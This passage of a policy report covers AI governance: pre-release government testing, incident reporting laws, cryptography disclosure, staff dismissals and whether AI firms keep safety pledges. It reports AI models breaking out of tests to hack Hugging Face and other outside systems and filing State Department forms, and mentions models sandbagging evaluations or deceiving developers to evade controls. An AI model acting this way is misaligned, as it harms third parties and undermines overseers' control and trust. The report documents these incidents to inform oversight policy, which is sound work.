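4. The developer releases the model more widely when it wants to, because the order rules out any licence or permit.

The law firm Latham & Watkins noted that the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before the public release. If a company plans to give its partners a model on 1 October, officials can start testing it at the beginning of September, and the public might not get it until November.

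The administration finished the detailed framework in August 2026 and briefed a handful of companies, but decided not to publish it. Outsiders know about it mostly from people briefed on the meetings, who told reporters that it covers only closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps to itself) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

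During the review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. They didn't make clear who would qualify as a trusted partner or whether foreign governments could. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it doesn't seem to have come out since.

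The framework's oddest term excludes open models, which anyone can download. A developer can withdraw a closed model or repair its safeguards, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so testing before release is most valuable for open models. The administration may have worried about burdening American open models while Chinese developers stayed outside the scheme. CAISI can still test an open model after release, but by then it can only warn people about it.

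It makes sense to keep the test secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them, or to do badly and stay below the threshold. The case for hiding the rules is much weaker, since knowing how long a review lasts, or who may use the model during it, wouldn't help anyone carry out an attack. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling", Fortune (2026) reported. Companies that missed the briefing may not volunteer for a review they know so little about, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

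Secret rules also make it hard to tell a request from an order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". An episode in June gives his complaint some support. Before the framework existed, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly set out plans for a limited rollout in a memo. No law obliged OpenAI to agree, but a company that wants the government's goodwill would find such a request hard to refuse.

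### When an agent leaves the test environment

Developers' own tests have caused some of the most serious incidents. Fortune reported that by early August 2026 Anthropic had confirmed three cases in which its models hacked into other organisations. OpenAI disclosed two further security breaches on 4 August, hours after officials briefed companies on the framework.

The break-in at Hugging Face and an incident involving the State Department show how much the public record can vary.

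| Stage | OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | Anthropic's test model and visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| It happened | 11–13 July 2026 | One application in May 2026 and 19 in August |
| The developer noticed | 19 July | No public date |
| The developer told the affected organisation | 20 July | By mid-October; no exact date is public |
| The public learned of the developer's role | 21 July | Mid-October |

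OpenAI acknowledged in a report on 26 August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Most of OpenAI's delay came before it noticed anything, so better monitoring would have saved far more time than a stricter reporting deadline.

Anthropic's incident did much less harm. Its test model filled in a public form on the State Department's website, but the department didn't process any of the applications, and nobody broke into the department's systems. Anthropic told the White House that the activity had stopped. It also published a report on several incidents without naming the systems involved, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

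Leaving out a victim's name can be fair because the victim may still have a weakness to fix, but leaving out the date of discovery mostly protects the developer. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic found the May application in May and was slow to tell the public, or found it in October and was slow to notice. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether to ask for faster reporting or better monitoring.

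### Reporting incidents to governments

Officials want to replace this patchwork with a national system. Emil Michael is building a channel for the Super Intelligence Force that should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, Stan reported. In October the task force described reporting as a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but didn't explain how it would check compliance. Michael discussed progress on national reporting standards at a meeting on 12 November, according to CNA. No detailed rules seem to have followed by 5 December.

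Two existing systems are much more specific. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required incident reports since January 2026. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

| | Super Intelligence Force | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
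| Trigger | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, without a published definition | Theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially raises catastrophic risk | Serious incidents, including deaths, severe disruption of infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches |
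| Deadline | None published | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | The federal government | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if the danger is imminent | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
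| Penalty | None published | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers | None in the code; under the AI Act, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the act's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The clause on deceptive models might be an exception, but it doesn't cover deception that a test was designed to bring out.

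The European code fits the break-in better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is injured. OpenAI learned of its models' role on 19 July, so a first report would have been due by 24 July. It is less clear whether the duty covers a model that the company hasn't yet released, since the AI Act mostly applies to models on the European market. The European Commission also couldn't fine model developers until August.

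The Frontier Model Forum argues for narrow reporting triggers. It warns that a broad definition would overwhelm officials with minor reports, and it says near misses belong in voluntary exchanges between companies. It also opposes deadlines that assume a company has already worked out the cause. The forum is hardly neutral, since its members would have to file the reports, but the federal list does need a definition. If "jailbreaks" means all jailbreaks, the developer of a popular chatbot might have to file reports constantly.

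The forum's objection to short deadlines is weaker, because the EU code lets a company send a brief first report, update it during the investigation, and explain the cause later. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's systems, the hospital needs to know that evening which computers to disconnect, but it can wait a month to learn how the developer trained the model.

A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company no reason to look harder for incidents. Any federal system should therefore set a minimum standard for monitoring tests as well as a deadline. The White House Accord requires companies to monitor their models, but each company writes its own standard.

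Reports to governments don't necessarily reach the public. California keeps individual reports out of its public records, though the state must publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. That is a reasonable compromise for technical details, but customers won't be able to learn from the summary which developers' agents repeatedly escape.

### The cryptography findings

Anthropic and OpenAI faced a much harder decision about disclosure when their models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. Anthropic had published some earlier findings. In July 2026 it described a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a better attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither attack affected any system in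 use.

The later findings are weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on. Researchers at the two companies found them separately while testing unreleased models, and both companies told the US government. On 2 December American security agencies called for rapid upgrades, and the NSA warned of a "significant threat". The next day, administration officials and the accord's signers repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

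Both descriptions can be true, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them when a practical method becomes available. This is a serious problem for an intelligence agency that must keep secrets for decades, even if bank accounts are in no immediate danger.

OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement on 5 December after finding cryptography flaws. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*, they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and exact discovery dates. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, and they had brought the replacement of their own cryptography forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

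Withholding the method protects the public because banks, phone makers and governments can't replace their cryptography in a week. To start, they need to know which systems to replace and what to use instead, but not how the attack works. Anthropic gave them part of this information by confirming that the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum encryption standards set by NIST, the US standards agency. Together with the July case, this suggests a sensible rule, which is to publish the method when nobody depends on the broken system and otherwise to warn people before explaining the attack.

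The case for hiding the dates is weaker. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", and the public can't check this without the dates. A foreign government might use the dates to estimate how much work the discovery took, but the companies could give them privately to the congressional intelligence committees without revealing anything to an attacker.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The companies appear to be continuing it, and argued in a statement that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries", according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a similar argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not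 less* (2026), while supporting careful disclosure.

The companies are probably right that others will find the same weaknesses eventually. But a short pause could still help if it gave people time to upgrade, and each new result is another secret a thief could steal from the company. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since the companies gain prestige from such discoveries and the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones.

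### The dismissals at OpenAI

Companies also decide what their staff may tell outsiders. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

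Korbak linked the dismissal to METR, an outside organisation that evaluates frontier models. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The company says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

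The public accounts don't settle who is right, because they don't show what information was at issue or exactly what the company's rules allowed. The accounts may also be partly compatible, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a genuine safety concern. OpenAI needs confidentiality rules because the company would be much easier to steal from if any employee could send out details of model weights or unfixed weaknesses.

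But an evaluator that hears only what managers have approved can't be much of a check on them. A safety researcher may know that a test was too easy, or that an earlier version of the model behaved worse. That information may embarrass the company without helping an attacker. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may make staff at OpenAI and elsewhere less willing to volunteer it.

SB 53 offers employees only partial protection. It bars developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to California's attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, so a researcher who took the same concern to an evaluator would have to rely on other laws or the company's own rules for protection.

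OpenAI has agreed under the accord to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The contract could let staff discuss test results and past incidents with the auditor without asking a manager, while keeping model weights and customers' data inside the company. If each conversation needs separate approval, a cautious employee will probably ask a lawyer before answering the auditor's questions.

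## Do firms keep the commitments they make at summits?

Researchers who have scored AI companies on their promises found that most kept the visible ones, such as publishing a safety framework, though some were late and several later loosened what they had published. There is little evidence on whether companies kept less visible commitments, such as protecting model weights. Nobody has shown that a pledge made an AI company more secure than it would have been without one.

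### Scoring the White House promises

The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers the eight promises that 16 companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. The researchers turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of them separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

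A company got a point only if it had published its own evidence by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, Google with 77 percent and Microsoft with 73 percent. Apple scored lowest, with four points, though it had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worse on most of the promises that concern security.

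| Promise | Average score | What companies had shown |
|---|---|---|
| Share information about risks | 53% | All 16 belonged to a government-run consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Have people attack models to find dangers | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the White House's list |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
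| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

The paper gives two averages for the commitment on model weights because it scores Palantir inconsistently. Palantir gets zero in the text but full marks in the results table, which changes the average by six points. With either average, this commitment had the least public evidence behind it.

A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence that the company guarded its weights; the company may still have guarded them. Only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a detailed account of how a company protects its weights would help a thief. But a company can confirm that it has an insider-threat programme without explaining how the programme catches people, and for each of the three questions about weights, at least one company had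 published enough to earn the point.

The scoring was generous in other ways. Every company got a point for belonging to the consortium, whatever it did there. Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92 percent, partly because those that generated neither got the points automatically.

A more basic problem is that the study didn't measure what firms were doing before they made their commitments. OpenAI hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 ahead of its release in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would do such testing. It kept the promise, but it might well have done the same without one. After the 2024 election, FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* similarly noted that it wasn't clear whether companies had acted only because of the pledge.

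FedScoop also asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises under President Trump. Only a handful commented publicly. Inflection said its commitments remained, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. A company that felt bound by its promises should have found the question easy to answer, though those that declined may have wanted to avoid annoying a new president.

### Did the Seoul signers publish their frameworks?

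Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments, which set the French summit of February 2025 as the deadline for publishing a safety framework. By late 2025 twelve had published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). All three Chinese signers were among the eight that had not.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six of the companies that missed the deadline: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two must be IBM and Samsung, the only other signers not among the twelve that published. In June 2026 Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

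Sixty percent of signers kept the most checkable promise in the text, which was to publish a framework. Anthropic and OpenAI had already done so in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so a few days before the Seoul meeting. The pledge could therefore have prompted at most nine companies to publish one.

The summit commitment probably did lead some firms to publish frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, dates xAI's first draft to 10 February 2025, the day the French summit opened, so xAI seems to have been working to the deadline. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, had not published frameworks. This comparison is limited because it covers only two companies, both Chinese, but it supports the same conclusion as the timing.

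### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company could meet the Seoul deadline with a weak framework. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

The scores measure AI companies against the nuclear industry, a standard the Seoul text never required, so they don't show whether companies kept their promises. A fairer comparison is with what rivals had already written. A company that copied the best existing passage on each point would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. The study discloses that SaferAI, the nonprofit behind it, had helped G42 write the framework that came third, which is a possible conflict of interest.

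Much of the weakness in these commitments comes from their wording. Many frameworks say only that the company "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, so a company that doesn't pause hasn't really broken its word.

Firms can also break well-worded commitments. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual report on the model. Its draft framework had also set specific limits for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the limits for hacking. xAI left those limits out of the final framework, which it published in August. The draft wasn't binding, but this is the clearest case of a company dropping a limit soon after exceeding it.

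### The latest company ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators collected up to 3 June. Scores use the American grade scale, where 4.0 is an A. The earlier scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

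| Company | Signed in Seoul? | Framework published? | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) |
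| DeepSeek | No | No | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Not rated | 0.33 (F) |

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but its score changed by only 0.03, so the lower grade reflects almost no change. xAI's score nearly halved, which is a real decline even allowing for two new indicators and one new panel member.

Signing the Seoul commitments does not reliably predict a company's rating. Z.ai, which signed, scored almost the same as Alibaba, which did not. Mistral signed but scored lowest, below both companies that had not signed. The top four companies all signed, but they are also large American developers with big safety teams, and they would probably have outscored the others without signing.

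The ratings have a serious gap on security. The institute says it can't assess how well companies protect model weights, because they rarely disclose this. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are true. For example, Anthropic and Meta told it that they had implemented most of their frameworks, which outsiders can't confirm.

A firm can also behave better than a rating based on its written policies would predict. OpenAI said in the survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Weeks later its models broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI told Hugging Face the day after noticing the break-in.

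Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several of the graders are prominent voices on the dangers of advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download models and add their own safeguards. That may explain part of Mistral's low score, but it doesn't explain why the company never published the framework it promised in Seoul.

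### Promises that companies later weakened

A company can also keep a promise for a while and then change it. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to danger limits.

Anthropic's change drew the most attention because its policy had been the model for others. In February 2026 the company published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) says that Anthropic revised the policy without consulting governments, safety researchers or the people the change might affect.

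A serious argument for the change is that if the most careful developer stops while its rivals carry on, the rivals may reach dangerous capabilities first and with worse safeguards. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise. A pledge to stop only if everyone else stops doesn't restrain any company until they reach an agreement, and the institute notes that the companies calling for a conditional pause haven't defined what would trigger it, what would end it or who would decide.

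Anthropic published its new policy with a long explanation, so it more or less followed the procedure the Seoul text set for changes. It is more doubtful that the new policy honours the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks the company can't keep below its limits. Someone counting published frameworks would have marked Anthropic as compliant before and after the change.

Zhu measured how common such changes are by tracing 710 commitments across twelve revisions of companies' frameworks. Companies made 306 substantive changes to existing commitments, and 230 of these (75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Counting the 173 new commitments as improvements would make gains and losses roughly equal, although a new reporting procedure may not make up for the loss of a limit.

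Companies often failed to point out what they had changed. For 64 percent of the important changes, the company's own summary didn't make clear which commitment had changed and in which direction. For 30 percent, it didn't even mention the general topic. By the stricter first measure, companies left out weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones (70 percent compared with 52 percent).

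In one of Zhu's examples, Google DeepMind had set a threshold at a model that speeds up AI research substantially ("e.g. 2x") compared with 2020–2024. The new version dropped the number and the dates, while the announcement said Google had "sharpened" its capability levels. In another, OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. The next version made outside evaluation optional, and OpenAI did not include this among the twelve items in its list of changes.

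Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the classification, and no second person independently checked it. The models often gave different answers on whether a vague summary counted as an announcement, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Their answers agreed much more closely on whether a commitment had become weaker.

### The Secure by Design pledge

A pledge run by CISA came closer to something outsiders could measure. In May 2024 the agency asked software makers to work towards seven goals within a year of signing. The goals were to get more customers to use multi-factor authentication, cut down on default passwords, reduce whole classes of flaws, and help customers install patches. Signers were also asked to publish a policy for people who report flaws, describe flaws fully in the public CVE catalogue, and give customers better evidence after a break-in.

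The pledge began with 68 companies, and CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* listed 267 in November 2024. Some reported changes to their products. Jack Cable, who worked on the pledge at CISA, pointed to Microsoft's wider use of multi-factor authentication, Google's safer coding methods and Fortinet's automatic security updates, according to The Record. Such changes are better evidence that firms kept their commitments than another policy document would be.

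The reporting terms of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* are weak. A company that makes measurable progress agrees to document it publicly, but one that makes none is only "encouraged" to tell the agency what went wrong. Each company also chooses how to measure its progress and may start with only some of its products. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports*, which link to the companies' own accounts, are therefore much more likely to include successes than failures.

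CISA knew this was a problem. Cable said the agency planned to work with a civil-society organisation that could independently assess progress. No such assessment seems to have appeared.

No one compared companies that signed the pledge with similar companies that didn't. CISA cited Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative as a sign of the campaign's success, but Microsoft started that programme in November 2023, six months before the pledge, after Chinese hackers broke into its customers' email. It therefore had strong reasons to improve its security whether or not it signed.

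Even a neutral observer could be misled by comparing each company's count of CVE entries before and after it signed. One of the seven goals was to publish those entries more fully, so a company that kept its promise could look less secure than one that ignored it. The share of customers using multi-factor authentication would be a better measure, since it should go up only if something has improved.

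### The White House Accord so far

It is too early to tell whether the signers of the September 2026 accord are complying, because their first deadlines fall on 31 December. The only result by 5 December was the timetable that CNA reported.

If a company has an auditor in January, it will not necessarily have hired one because of the accord. The companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had already promised to, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Anthropic, for example, had committed to third-party audits in its own framework before the accord, so an audit there might show only that it kept an older promise.

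The accord could bring about more change in internal audit. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve frameworks didn't mention an internal audit function. If a signer had no such team in September and has one in January, the accord is a likely cause. Each company could settle the matter by publishing which of the four layers it had in place on the day it signed.

### Why signers differ from other companies

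Comparing signers with non-signers can be a misleading test of a pledge, because the firms that sign may already differ from those that don't. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent and the other ten companies 41 percent. This gap isn't good evidence that the forum makes companies more responsible, because its members are among the richest AI developers and had safety teams and lawyers before they joined. They also build the kind of models that the promises were about, whereas Salesforce and Adobe mostly don't.

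The first seven companies to sign also scored higher, averaging 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the promises fitted the early signers' existing business better. This is plausible, since those companies took part in the talks that produced the text.

Selection can also make pledges look less effective than they are, because companies with bad reputations have more to gain from signing. If those companies perform poorly afterwards, a pledge might appear to have had no effect even if it helped.

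A fair test needs a comparison group of similar companies that didn't sign, measurements from before and after the signing, and data that the companies didn't choose. Microsoft and Amazon didn't join the accord, so they could serve as a small comparison group.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the signers' models broke into outside systems ten times in the year before the accord and five times in the year after. If the number at the other two companies, Microsoft and Amazon, also halved, from four to two, the most likely explanation would be that all the companies learned from the incidents of summer 2026. If it had stayed at four, there would be stronger evidence that the accord helped, although two companies are far too few for a firm conclusion.

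The numbers would also have to come from outside the companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its models accessing outside systems without permission. A company that monitors its tests more closely will find more such cases, so an improvement in safety could look like a decline. Reports from victims, or from auditors who use the same method at every company, would be more reliable.

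### Responsible Care

Nobody has run such a test on AI pledges, but economists have run one on pledges by chemical companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association started its Responsible Care programme in the United States in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and relations with their neighbours. At first the association required no outside audits and expelled nobody for ignoring the codes.

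Researchers could check the results because a federal law required large plants to report their toxic releases every year, whether or not their owners had joined. Andrew King and Michael Lenox used these reports in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) to compare members' plants with other chemical plants over about a decade, adjusting for each chemical's toxicity and each plant's size and line of business.

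King and Lenox found that dirtier companies were more likely to join the programme and that members improved more slowly than non-members. Some companies may have used the pledge to look respectable while others did the work.

Companies might have joined Responsible Care because they expected trouble with pollution, in which case the programme didn't cause their slower progress. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger addressed this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) by using the characteristics of a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

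The programme's members had also promised to reduce accidents, and they seem to have kept that promise while neglecting the one on pollution. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two researchers found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by roughly 70 percent.

The most likely reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on people who live nearby. If AI companies behave similarly, they would probably take more care to prevent the theft of model weights, which would cost them a lot of money, than to stop their agents from breaking into other people's networks. Pledges would then be least effective against the harms that outsiders most need them to prevent.

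### The 33/50 programme

In 1991, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited thousands of companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995, compared with 1988. About 1,300 joined. The country as a whole reached the 50 percent goal a year early, and the EPA declared the program a success.

The goal was easier to meet than it sounds because the baseline allowed cuts made between 1988 and 1991, before the programme existed, to count towards it. Economists have argued ever since about how much of the remaining reduction the programme caused.

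Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon concluded in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (1999) that participation had cut chemical companies' releases significantly between 1991 and 1993. Their analysis allowed for the fact that some types of company were more likely to join.

Gamper-Rabindran challenged this in *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?* (2006). Two of the 17 chemicals damaged the ozone layer, and the law required companies to phase them out. Once she excluded those two and weighted the rest by their danger to health, the programme no longer seemed to have reduced emissions in several industries, including chemicals. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna also found, in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?* (2007), that participants' releases had been falling before they joined and that the later cuts mostly continued that trend.

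Xiang Bi and Madhu Khanna returned to the question in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (2012), using data on individual plants. They left out the two ozone-damaging chemicals and still found that participation had reduced releases.

The 33/50 programme probably did some good, but much less than the headline figure suggests. It had numerical targets, a legally required public record and over a thousand participants, yet after two decades economists still disagreed about whether it worked. This suggests that AI pledges will be hard to judge quickly.

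### What separated success from failure

One difference between the programmes is that the industry's own association ran Responsible Care, while the EPA, which could also inspect and fine participants, ran 33/50. Robert Innes and Abdoul Sam found in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (2008) that companies in 33/50 cut their pollution and faced fewer inspections afterwards, so they had something to gain from the regulator's goodwill.

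Jodi Short and Michael Toffel reached a similar conclusion in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They found that plants that had promised the EPA they would police themselves were more likely to follow through where regulators monitored them closely. Voluntary promises seem to work better when they are combined with enforcement than when they replace it.

The threat of expulsion also matters, because a bad company has little reason to join a programme that will expose it. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003). A forestry programme that expelled members that broke its rules attracted relatively clean companies, while Responsible Care, which did not expel members, attracted dirtier ones.

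By these standards, the AI pledges look weak. No company seems to have lost its place on the White House or Seoul lists for breaking a promise, and Mistral is still on the Seoul list even though it has no framework. The accord is stronger because it has dates, auditors and follow-up by officials including the head of the Federal Trade Commission, but it too has no rule for removing a signer.

### How far each finding reaches

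On the four levels of evidence, only the chemical programmes have studies that measured harm in members and non-members alike.

| Finding | Highest level reached | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 White House signers belonged to an information-sharing forum | Attendance | What they shared there |
| Twelve of 20 Seoul signers published frameworks | Published policy | Whether they follow them |
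| Zhu's count of weakened commitments | Published policy | Whether practice weakened too |
| Wang and colleagues' scores | Some current practice, as companies describe it | What companies did before they signed |
| Future of Life Institute grades | Some current practice, partly self-reported | Weight security, and the effect of any pledge |
| Secure by Design progress reports | Changed practice, as companies describe it | What non-signers did, and whether break-ins fell |
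| White House Accord | A signed text with deadlines | Everything due from 31 December |
| Responsible Care | Changed outcome: more pollution but fewer accidents than at similar plants | Whether AI companies would respond in the same way |
| 33/50 | Changed outcome: lower releases | How much of the fall the programme caused |

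## Does sharing information make firms more secure?

In theory, sharing threat information can make companies safer at lower cost, but each company has an incentive to let others do the work. Auditors have found low participation and poor data in the US government's main automated exchange. Few researchers have checked whether companies that share later have fewer breaches, and the studies closest to the question disagree. Aviation and nuclear power have stronger records, partly because they have rules that the AI security forums lack.

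### Two economic models

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two companies that each spend money to prevent a breach. Each extra dollar lowers the risk by less than the one before. If a company shares what it learns, part of its spending also protects the other. They assumed that a breach costs a company the same amount whatever happens to its rival. This assumption favours sharing, because a real bank might win customers from a hacked competitor.

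Invented numbers can illustrate their simplest case. Suppose two companies would each spend 10 on security without sharing information. If each shares half of what it learns, each spends about 6.7 and gets another 3.3 worth of protection from the other, so both are as safe as before for a third less money.

Suppose one company stops sharing while the other continues. The one still sharing gets no help, so it goes back to spending 10. Half of that spending still protects the silent company, which can cut its own spending to 5. Sharing therefore has a hidden drawback for a company, because its partner can spend less and then provides less benefit in return. Gordon and colleagues concluded that, without further incentives, the only stable outcome is for neither company to share.

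They also showed that sharing can make a company slightly less secure. In one example, a company that receives help cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185 to 0.194 percent. The company still comes out ahead because it saves more than the extra risk costs, but its customers may not, since the model includes only the companies' losses. An information exchange could therefore benefit all its members without reducing break-ins.

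Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by assuming that customers buy more from companies with better security. In their model, two companies first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then compete on price. Sharing carries a risk of leaks. In January 2003, for example, the security company NGSS cut ties with the reporting centre CERT, accusing it of passing details of flaws to outsiders, including potential competitors.

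In this model, when one company shares or invests more, the other does too. Sharing is worth more when the companies sell similar products, and larger companies gain more from it. Leading AI developers are large and sell similar products, so they should be keen to share.

The two models differ mainly on whether better security attracts customers. A bank choosing between two firewalls probably cares how well each supplier keeps up with new attacks, but someone choosing a chatbot is unlikely to know whether its developer exchanges jailbreaks with rivals. Even Gal-Or and Ghose found that companies would need extra incentives to share as much as would be best for society. More than two decades after the first of these papers, *Cyberattacks, Operational Disruption, and Investment in Resilience Measures* (August, Noh and colleagues, 2025) still called it unclear whether companies would share voluntarily.

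### An invented example: Elm and Oak

Elm and Oak are two invented companies that face the same attackers. Investigating an intrusion costs a company 4 and saves it 3 in future losses. If it shares the results, the other company saves 5, perhaps because it can block the attack before it does any damage. The table shows what each company gains overall.

| | Oak investigates and shares | Oak does nothing |
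|---|---|---|
| Elm investigates and shares | Elm 4, Oak 4 | Elm −1, Oak 5 |
| Elm does nothing | Elm 5, Oak −1 | Elm 0, Oak 0 |

If Oak shares, Elm gets 4 by sharing too and 5 by doing nothing. If Oak does nothing, Elm loses 1 by sharing and gets 0 by doing nothing. Elm is therefore better off by 1 if it does nothing, whatever Oak does, and the same is true of Oak. So both do nothing and get 0, although each would get 4 if both shared.

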